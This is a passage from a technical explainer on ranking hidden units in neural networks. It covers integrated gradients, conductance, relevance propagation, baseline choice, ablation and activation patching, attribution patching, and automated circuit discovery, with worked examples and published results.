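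One remedy is to average the gradient over several inputs. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, define a unit's internal influence as

influence of unit j = average of ∂F/∂h_j over a chosen set of inputs

The set might be a single image, all images of a class, or a series of blends between a baseline and an image. When the score was "sports car" minus "convertible", the most influential channel in a middle layer of VGG-16 mostly picked out the car's hard top.

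Leino and colleagues also tested whether choosing neurons by influence works better than choosing them by activation. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, they set all but the chosen ones to zero and measured recall, the share of a class's images that the network still recognized. The table gives the recall for five random ImageNet classes. Precision was 1.0 in every case.

| Class | Whole network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
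|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

As few as 1 percent of the neurons could match the whole network when the researchers selected them by influence, but selection by activation required at least half of the layer. The recalls somewhat overstate how well both methods perform, because the researchers tried many group sizes and kept the best.

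### Integrated gradients

Internal influence is a rate. It estimates how fast the score would change with a unit's activation, but leaves out how far that activation moved. Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients method includes both for the network's inputs. It follows a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each input moved:

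IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

The exact attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 points. The result is easy to check, because if the attributions' total is far from F(x) − F(x′), the sum used too few points.

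Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the units. In the earlier toy network, the score was 4 · max(a, b) + d, with a = 1, b = 0.9 and d = 1. If all the activations grow in proportion from zero, a stays larger than b throughout, so a gets 4, d gets 1 and b gets nothing. Gradient times activation gave the same result, and a's share is still ten times the effect of removing a. If b instead rises to 0.9 before a starts to increase, b gets 3.6 and a gets only 0.4.

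A unit's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average change in the score when that unit is switched on, taken over every possible order of switching the units on one at a time. SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Here the values are 2.2 for a and 1.8 for b. All of these divisions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede in a similar example that preferring one seems somewhat subjective.

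They nonetheless argued that integrated gradients is the natural choice, because it is the only single-path method that satisfies a list of reasonable requirements. Later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give four corrected versions. One requires linearity, completeness, zero credit for irrelevant inputs, and a condition on symmetric inputs. A LessWrong post, *Interpretability*, adds a requirement for hidden layers, that attributions should behave consistently when the layer's coordinates change, and derives integrated gradients from it. These results help only an analyst who accepts the requirements.

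### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden units. The conductance of a unit is the part of the inputs' attribution that flows through it. Their formula multiplies the gradient of the score with respect to the unit by the gradient of the unit with respect to each input, and adds up the results:

Cond_j = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h_j) · (∂h_j/∂x_i) dα

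Computing this directly is slow, since it needs the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every input. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over inputs is unnecessary. By the chain rule, Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂h_j/∂x_i is simply the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the line. So

Cond_j = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h_j) · (dh_j/dα) dα

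It follows in two lines that the conductances of a layer add up to the change in the score:

Σ_j Cond_j = ∫₀¹ Σ_j (∂F/∂h_j) · (dh_j/dα) dα = ∫₀¹ (dF/dα) dα

= F(x) − F(x′)

The first line uses the chain rule, and the second uses the fundamental theorem of calculus. The proof assumes that all information passes through the layer. In a transformer, skip connections carry information around each MLP layer, so the conductances of that layer's neurons alone may not add up to the whole change.

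Shrikumar and colleagues call the simpler calculation neuron integrated gradients. It takes four steps:

1. Make n blends between the baseline and the input, in equal steps.
2. Run each blend through the network and record the unit's activation and the gradient of the score with respect to it.
3. Multiply each gradient by the change in activation since the previous blend.
4. Add up the products.

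Three small networks show how the measures differ. Each has a single hidden unit y and a baseline of x = 0. They follow examples by Dhamdhere and colleagues, but the first two are corrected here because the printed versions do not work.

In a simple example of saturation, y = 2x and the output is min(y, 1). At x = 1, y is 2 and the output is flat, so the gradient is zero. Gradient times activation therefore gives y a score of 0, even though the output rose from 0 to 1. Conductance adds up the slope as y increases, which is 1 until y reaches 1 and 0 afterwards, so it gives y a score of 1. (The paper has max instead of min, but max(y, 1) is still rising at y = 2.) The four-step sum is 0.8 with five blends and 0.96 with 25.

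For overshoot, let y = x and let the output be max(y − 1, 0). At x = 1.1 the output is 0.1. The gradient is 1, so gradient times activation gives 1.1, eleven times the whole output, much as it overstated unit a in the toy network. Conductance gives 0.1. (The paper places the input just below 1, where the gradient is zero and nothing overshoots.)

The sign error appears when y = −x and the output is y. At x = 1 the output is −1, but internal influence is +1 because the output rises when y rises. Conductance multiplies this by the change in y as x goes from 0 to 1, which is −1, and so gives −1.

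| Case | Change in output | Gradient times activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Overshoot | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Sign | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The examples favour conductance because the layer has only one unit, so completeness guarantees that conductance gives the right answer. Internal influence correctly describes what would happen if the unit's activation increased, which is a different question.

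### How well the measures predict removal

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared the measures on a GoogLeNet network trained on ImageNet. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters that a measure ranked highest, removed them one at a time, and recorded the drop in the top class's logit. They then correlated the measure with these drops. They repeated the comparison on a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews, using 100 sentences.

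| Measure | Correlation with removal, images | Correlation with removal, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

A unit's activation hardly predicted the effect of removing it. On the sentiment network, internal influence gave scores with the wrong sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to the method leaving out how much each unit's value changed, a factor that was mostly negative in that network.

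They discount the win for gradient times activation because, they argue, removing filters one by one is much like measuring a gradient with a large step, so the test inherently favours gradients. That is a fair reason not to call gradient times activation the better measure of contribution in general. But an analyst choosing which single filters to remove has no reason to discount the result, because the test measured the effect of removing single filters. The image figures also cover different filters for each measure, so small differences between them mean little.

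Conductance outperformed internal influence most clearly when Dhamdhere and colleagues removed several filters together. When they removed filters in order of conductance, the network's answer changed after an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters. Only three images required removing more than ten, and the maximum was 16. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the answer for five of the 100 images. They did not report the same test for gradient times activation or for random filters.

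In another experiment, they used each measure to pick filters for telling five classes apart, then trained a simple classifier on those filters alone. Averaged over four sets of classes, five filters chosen by conductance gave 69 percent accuracy, compared with 57 percent for gradient times activation, 49 percent for internal influence and 47 percent for activation. With 20 filters, conductance and gradient times activation were close, at 88 and 84 percent. The experiment tests whether the chosen filters carry information about the class, but not whether the network uses them.

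Shrikumar and colleagues tested larger groups of neurons in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They reset the 10 percent of a layer's neurons that had moved furthest from their baseline activations, then compared the actual change in the score with the sum of the neurons' contributions. In the second convolutional layer, conductance was off by 255.5 on average and gradient times difference from baseline by 255.3. DeepLIFT was off by 145.7, and took 15 seconds instead of more than nine minutes. DeepLIFT replaces the gradient at each step with the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input, and has an extra rule for interacting inputs. Without that rule, its error was 255.1. Shrikumar and Kundaje, who helped create DeepLIFT, caution that conductance and gradient times difference from baseline may not have similar errors in other networks.

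Researchers still use conductance, sometimes for groups of units much larger than a filter. In *Model-Specific Task Similarity for Vision-Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026) computed it for whole blocks of image encoders to predict which model would suit a new task. They had no class labels, so they used the length of the encoder's output vector as the score. Across five models, the distances between tasks, measured by these block profiles, had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.13 with differences in accuracy. This was still better than comparing text descriptions of the tasks.

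### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, reaches a complete division by a different route. It starts with the score at the output and passes it down layer by layer. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the contributions in every layer should add up to the logit. In the basic rule, each unit shares its relevance among the units below in proportion to what each one supplied:

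R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) · R_j

Here a_i is the activation of the lower unit i, and w_ij is its weight to the upper unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 10 received 6 from one neuron and 2 from another, those neurons get relevances of 7.5 and 2.5. ReLUs and other activation functions pass relevance through unchanged.

The rule becomes unstable when inputs nearly cancel. If the unit has a relevance of 10 and received 6 and −5 from two neurons, the rule assigns them 60 and −50. A common fix adds a constant ε to the denominator. With ε = 1, the neurons get 30 and −25, which are smaller but add up to only 5, so half of the relevance is lost. On a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same numbers as gradient times activation, so the practical differences between the two methods come from modified rules like this one.

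An analyst can stop the process at any layer and rank the units there. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used this method to score attention heads, the parallel parts of a transformer's attention layers.

Transformers need additional rules, partly because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to produce 2, input times gradient assigns 2 to each factor, counting the product twice. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, assigns half to each factor and has separate rules for the softmax and for normalization layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient version that needs only one backward pass. This version changes how the gradient is calculated at these steps, then multiplies each input by the resulting gradient.

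*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early versions of LRP for transformers applied special rules only inside attention and skipped the MLP layers. These versions are unsuitable for ranking MLP neurons. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which applies rules to the basic operations that an automatic differentiation library records during a run, so each type of model doesn't need new rules.

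In concept relevance propagation, the analyst chooses a unit and follows only the relevance that passes through it, to see which lower units it depended on. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) traces a VGG-16 channel that responds to animals on branches. For a picture of a bee-eater, a type of bird, the relevance led down to channels for feathers, threads or fur and for horizontal structures.

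Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. The chain rule holds for gradients but not for the ratios these methods use, so the result depends on how a network divides its calculation into steps. The objection is strongest for attributions to the input. Two such networks may have entirely different hidden units, so when the methods are used to rank hidden units, the objection applies only to the part of the network between those units and the output.

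### Libraries

Captum, an open-source library for PyTorch, covers most of the gradient methods. The paper *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) divides the library's algorithms into three groups with easily confused names. Primary attribution explains the output by the inputs, and neuron attribution explains one hidden neuron by the inputs. Ranking hidden units for an output requires the third group, layer attribution. Layer conductance follows the activations as the input changes, while layer integrated gradients draws a straight line between the layer's activations on the baseline and on the image, so the two can disagree. Layer Grad-CAM adds up the channels to make a heat map, so it does not rank them.

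| Library | Framework | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | PyTorch | Gradient times activation, internal influence, conductance, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM for hidden layers |
| Zennit | PyTorch | LRP with a choice of rules for each layer; a companion package adds concept relevance propagation |
| LXT | PyTorch | AttnLRP for transformers |
| iNNvestigate | Keras with TensorFlow | LRP, integrated gradients and several older methods, mostly for inputs |
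| Xplique | Mainly TensorFlow | Attribution to inputs, concept methods and evaluation metrics |

In *iNNvestigate Neural Networks!*, Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) deliberately describe their library as "analyzing" networks rather than explaining them. Both iNNvestigate and Captum also include guided backpropagation, an older method whose pictures change little even when a network's weights are randomized.

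Captum was still in use in 2026, when *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* used it in a study of depression detection from brain recordings. The 2019 release of iNNvestigate supported only the TensorFlow version of Keras, so users with newer software should check compatibility first. A linear model is a quick test for any of these libraries, because the gradient methods should all return the weight times the input's difference from the baseline.

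### Choosing the baseline

Every complete attribution divides up the difference between the score for an input and the score for a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image, so that the attributions add up to roughly the input's score. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists five mathematical choices behind any such method, including what it means for a feature to be absent.

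In the toy network, unit d had a value of 1 on both images. Its contribution is 1 when the baseline is all zeros. If the other image is the baseline, unit d contributes nothing because its value did not change, and the total to divide falls from 5 to 4. Both answers are valid, since the first explains why the score is 5 and the second explains why it is higher than 1. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) also argues for explicit baselines because they make it clear which question is being answered. It also warns about baselines that could never occur, such as the average of many states.

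For a question like "why zebra and not horse?", a picture of a horse is a natural baseline, and the score can be the difference between the two logits. But the line from one picture to the other passes through blends of the two that are unlike anything in the training data, and conductance may credit units for how they react to these blends.

The choice of baseline affects the results. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet pictures, using a measure that removes and restores pixels in order of importance. Integrated gradients scored 0.16 with a black image as the baseline, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the picture. A variant called guided integrated gradients scored higher with the black image (0.25 against 0.16) but slightly lower with the blurred copy (0.29 against 0.30).

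Such measures need their own baseline, since something has to replace the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for a linear model, this choice determines which method scores best. Gradient times input and integrated gradients are optimal if zeros replace the pixels, while the plain gradient is optimal if random noise replaces them. A good benchmark result may therefore mean only that the method and the benchmark used the same baseline.

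Some researchers average over many baselines instead of using one. *FRInGe* (2026) describes expected gradients, which draws baselines from a reference distribution, usually the training data. It also describes an application in particle physics where averaging over background events gave more meaningful results than a baseline of zero. Averaging reduces the dependence on any one baseline, but the analyst still chooses which baselines to include, and comparing an image with an average over all ImageNet classes measures something different from comparing it with an average over horses.

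### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive attribution can be no better than a random guess for predicting whether more of the feature would raise the score, although people often use it that way. Their result, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, rests on two premises. First, the attribution method must be complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are. Linear means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. Second, the range of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near an input is little guide to its behaviour elsewhere, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

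A complete method can give a feature the same attribution in two models that respond in opposite ways when the feature increases. Suppose each model has one feature, x, and a score that is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. Model A's score equals x, while Model B's score rises to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls to 1 at the input. A complete method must give x an attribution of 1 in both models because both scores rise by 1 from the baseline, yet increasing x further raises A's score and lowers B's. The same construction works for every feature in a model that sums a separate function of each feature, because integrated gradients and SHAP then attribute to each feature the change in its own function.

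Integrated gradients has both properties, so they do not contradict each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) mistakenly reports that the theorem shows they do. The theorem concerns the worst case over a large class of models, so it does not show that attributions usually fail, and they may be more reliable for a particular network.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes that the proof relies on complicated functions with many linear pieces. It proves that attributions to individual features can also fail on very simple functions if a single group of features is correlated. It also finds that attributing to groups of features can work where individual attributions fail. For hidden units, this is a reason to score redundant neurons together.

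Other replies question what attributions are supposed to provide. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still give no information beyond the prediction. The one-feature example is such a case, because the attribution of 1 just restates the difference between two outputs. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) criticizes the requirements, showing that methods that satisfy the usual ones tend to produce similar attributions.

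The theorems are about input features, but the part of a network above a hidden layer is also a function, and its inputs are that layer's activations. Attributions describe this function exactly if it is a single linear step, as in CAM, but the same problem arises if it is many layers deep. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding precisely what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. In the example, one run at x = 1.1 is enough, because model A gives a score of 1.1 and model B gives 0.9. The equivalent for a hidden unit is to change its activation and rerun the layers above it.

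## What happens when a unit is removed or swapped

An analyst who changes a unit's activation and reruns the network has to choose the new value, and that choice determines what the experiment measures.

### Choosing the new value

There are three common choices.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It asks how much the score depends on the unit being active at all.
- Mean ablation uses the unit's average over a dataset. It asks whether the unit's departure from its usual value matters.
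- Resample ablation uses the unit's activation on another input. It asks whether the score depends on what the unit registers as different between the two inputs. This is the same operation as activation patching.

Suppose a unit adds twice its activation to the zebra score, and its activation is 5 on a zebra picture, 3 on a horse picture and 4 on average. Zero ablation lowers the zebra picture's score by 10, mean ablation by 2, and resampling from the horse picture by 4. All three figures are correct, but someone asking why the network chose zebra over horse needs the third.

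Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the chosen inputs. For example, when a language model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, zero ablation can delete the information that leads it to predict a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information, so the experiment isolates the choice between the names.

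Resampling also lets the analyst choose which information to change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Swapping in activations from an Italian version of the prompt shows where the model stores the language, and using activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark.

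### Patching one contrastive pair

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted one, "The Colosseum is in". The score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the score.
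3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but give one unit its stored clean value.
4. Calculate the share of the score that the unit restored:

effect = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every unit of interest.

If the clean score is 4, the corrupted score is −3 and the patched score is 0.5, patching the unit restores 3.5 of the 7-point difference between the clean and corrupted scores, an effect of 0.5.

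The analyst can also do the reverse, running the clean prompt, giving one unit its corrupted value, and measuring how far the score falls. Heimersheim and Nanda call restoring a clean value "denoising" and inserting a corrupted value "noising". Denoising tests whether the unit's clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour on the corrupted prompt, while noising tests whether that value is necessary to keep the behaviour on the clean prompt.

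The two directions disagree when units work together. Suppose units A and B feed a third unit, C:

| How C works | Units with an effect when restored | Units with an effect when corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C |

If C depends on both A and B, restoring only A does nothing because B is still corrupted. If either one is enough for C, corrupting only A does nothing because B is still intact. Units a and b in the toy network are close to the second case, so copying either one's value into the run on the other image had a large effect, while swapping out either one had little or none.

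Denoising can give a late unit a high effect without revealing the earlier steps it relies on, so "sufficient" has a narrow meaning here. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean activation already includes the head's output. Restoring the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. In this example, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words.

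Path patching changes what one chosen later component receives from a unit and leaves the unit's other connections alone. This can show whether the unit affects the output directly or only through another unit.

Patching can find only units whose values differ between the two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate units that track the politician, but it will miss units that indicate only that the answer is a country, since their values are the same on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda advise searching with pairs that differ slightly, then confirming the result on a wider range of prompts.

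They also prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can still mislead in denoising experiments. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one, so a patch that simply damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a success. Checking the two logits separately shows whether this has happened.

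### Activations the network never produces on its own

A drop in the score after ablation may mean that the network needed the unit's information, or that the later layers malfunctioned because they received a value that never occurred in training. Zero is such a value for the neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment, because their activations stayed near a level far from zero.

Random noise carries a similar risk. Some researchers create the corrupted input by adding noise to a prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping the key words for similar ones. When they looked for the MLP layers that recall facts in the language model GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times higher than the peak from swapping words.

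Indirect object identification (IOI) is a well-studied task in which a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave the book to" and should answer "Mary". In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, does this. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, S-Inhibition heads steer attention away from it, and Name Mover heads copy the other name to the output.

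Noise and word replacement identified different heads as important. With noise, one head that normally helps to detect the repeated name appeared to harm performance. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise had largely wiped out this head's usual attention pattern, which they describe as tentative evidence that noise breaks the model's normal mechanism. They recommend replacing words instead, but do not claim that results from noise are false in general.

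Even a value from a real input can create an unfamiliar state, because the patched unit now disagrees with its neighbours.

### Units that compensate

When researchers ablate a Name Mover head in GPT-2 small, other heads that are normally inactive on the task start copying the name. These backup heads make the ablated head look less important than it is. In a 2023 study of such self-repair, McGrath and colleagues found that compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that contributes 1 to the logit difference lowers the difference by only about 0.3.

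Backup heads are harder to spot than unit b in the toy network, which was active all along, because they may show nothing unusual in recordings of normal runs. One check is to patch only the path from the head being studied to the output. The backup heads still receive their normal inputs and do not react, so this measures the head's direct contribution. Another check is to ablate the head and its suspected backups together.

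### Directions that work through an inactive route

Patching can also make a unit look more important than it is. The problem arises with directions. To patch along a direction v of length 1, the analyst measures how far the activations of the two inputs extend along v, and moves the current activations by the difference:

new activations = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Here h holds the layer's activations on the current input and h′ those on the other input.

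Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show what can go wrong with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and the output is 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃, which equals x. Unit h₁ follows the input but has no connection to the output. Unit h₂ has a connection but is always zero. Only h₃ carries the signal.

Consider a patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The two inputs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds 2 to h₁ and 2 to h₂. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ would give the same output, but this patch leaves h₃ unchanged. The difference in h₁ determines the size of the patch, and the patch changes the output through h₂, which the network never uses on its own.

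Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has a desired effect on the output, in this case making the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. They trained one direction in the MLP neurons of layer 8, which researchers had earlier found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and add to.

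| Patched part | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, yet patching one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Removing the part of that direction that cannot reach the output eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test.

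An MLP layer with 3,072 neurons may write only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of its activations then have no effect on its output, so the layer has many disconnected directions. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect misleading directions in many MLP layers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, dispute this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that the test also rejects h₃, the unit that really carries the signal. When they drop the disconnected part of the h₃ direction, the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5. However, they leave the remaining direction shorter than the length of 1 that the patching formula requires. Rescaling it gives the full 5, but the misleading direction then also gives 5, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. Neither version of the test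 can distinguish the two directions in this small network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there and base their argument on real models.

In the rest of their reply, which concerns those real models, Wu and colleagues regard a direction that flips 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that a model can lose half of its logit difference by going from 50.5 to 50.25 percent confidence. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that consistently removes half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone. A second experiment, on factual recall, is weaker because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it may not work for any other fact.

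The two groups agree on where the name information is. In Wu and colleagues' own run, DAS flipped about 70 percent of answers when applied to the residual stream and 4 percent when applied to the MLP layer. The groups disagree over whether the MLP direction is an illusion or a real but unused capacity of the network. Either way, the direction does not explain the model's normal behaviour. Anyone patching a trained direction should compare the result with patching the whole layer, repeat the patch without the disconnected part, and test the direction on pairs not used in training.

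### Estimating every patch at once

Exact patching needs a separate forward run for each unit and each input. A vision transformer with 3,072 MLP neurons in each of its 12 layers has 36,864 in total. Patching each neuron on 500 images, at all positions at once, takes 36,864 × 500 = 18,432,000 forward runs.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with the first-order Taylor estimate behind gradient times activation, taking the unit's value on the other input as the baseline. Let f(h) be the score on the clean input as a function of one unit's activation, with h its clean value and h′ its value on the other input. The exact effect of the patch is

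f(h′) − f(h) = (h′ − h) · f′(h) + ½(h′ − h)² · f″(h) + …

Dropping everything after the first term leaves

estimated effect = (h′ − h) · ∂score/∂h

One forward run on the clean input gives h for every unit, one forward run on the other input gives h′, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The 500 images therefore require 1,000 forward runs and 500 backward passes.

Whether the saving matters depends on the model. At 1,000 images a second, 18.4 million runs take about five hours, so exact patching is practical for this vision transformer. If the network has 197 positions (196 image patches and one summary position), patching every neuron at each position separately would take about six weeks. For larger models, exact patching is impractical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a single prompt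 of 1,024 tokens.

The first-order estimate can be inaccurate when the change is large or the score curves sharply. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the estimated and exact effects of connections in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be too large.

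For ranking, the worst errors are important units that get an estimate near zero. Kramár and colleagues found two causes:

- Attention can saturate. If a head already gives almost all of its attention to one token, a small change has no effect and the gradient is close to zero, even though the full patch would redirect the head. Their remedy recalculates the attention exactly and uses the gradient only for the layers after it.
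- Opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a unit raises the score directly by 1 and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the estimate for the later layers is 10 percent too large, the total comes to only 0.01. Their remedy blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the results, which takes an extra backward pass for each layer.

They also average the absolute values of the estimates over input pairs, so that a unit with strong effects in both directions does not end up near zero. They recommend patching the highest-ranked units exactly to weed out false alarms. They patch random groups of the remaining units to look for ones the estimate missed.

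### Searching for circuits

A ranking of units doesn't show how they connect, so circuit searches usually rank the connections, or edges. Each component of a transformer reads the sum of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream, so there is an edge from every earlier component to every later one. Patching an edge changes the earlier component's output only for the later component on that edge.

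*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which removes edges one at a time. Sawant and Krejčí describe it as working backwards from the output:

1. Treat the network as a graph of components and edges.
2. Start at the output and take each edge that leads into it.
3. Replace the value on that edge with its value on the corrupted input, and run the network.
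4. If the output moves further from the full network's output by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Continue with the next component towards the input, until no edges remain to test.

The usual measure D of the distance between outputs is the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If C is the current circuit, ACDC removes edge e when

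D(C without e) − D(C) < τ

Because each decision is final, the order of testing matters when units are redundant. In the toy network, removing a lowers the score by 0.4 while b is present, but removing b afterwards lowers it by 3.6. If the search removes a unit only when the drop is below a threshold between these two values, it removes whichever of a and b it tests first and keeps the other.

ACDC needs a forward run for every edge it tests. Syed and colleagues replaced these runs with attribution patching, a method called edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from component u to component v,

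EAP score = (x′ᵤ − xᵤ) · ∂L/∂xᵥ

Here xᵤ and x′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs, L is the score, and xᵥ is the clean input to v. All edges into v share the same gradient, so one backward pass gives the gradients for the whole graph. The analyst keeps the k edges with the largest absolute edge scores.

On two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had traced by hand. EAP cannot use the KL divergence from the clean output as its metric, because that divergence is at its minimum on the clean input, so its gradients there are zero. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. This combination did better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

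EAP-IG reduces the problem of flat gradients by borrowing from integrated gradients. It averages the gradient at m points between the corrupted and clean inputs to v:

EAP-IG score = (x′ᵤ − xᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂xᵥ, with the k-th gradient taken at x′ᵥ + (k/m)(xᵥ − x′ᵥ)

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) write both formulas with clean minus corrupted, which reverses the signs but does not change a ranking by absolute value. Their library, CircuitKIT, uses EAP-IG as its recommended default.

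*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the paper that introduced EAP-IG, argues against judging a circuit by its resemblance to a known one. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90 percent of the components in the hand-traced IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0 percent, meaning it reproduced none of the model's performance. On a subject-verb agreement task, the EAP circuit with about 250 edges overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but performed much worse. It was probably missing one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP layer.

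### How the ablation affects the verdict

To measure faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the score with that of the full model:

faithfulness = 100 · (score with only the circuit intact) / (score of the full model)

Wang and colleagues reported 87 percent for their IOI circuit after replacing the outputs of components outside the circuit with averages at specific positions in the sentence. Miller and colleagues varied these choices one by one. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the figures substantially, with a median well over 100 percent when they kept the specific positions. Using values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the figures, as did ablating at every position.

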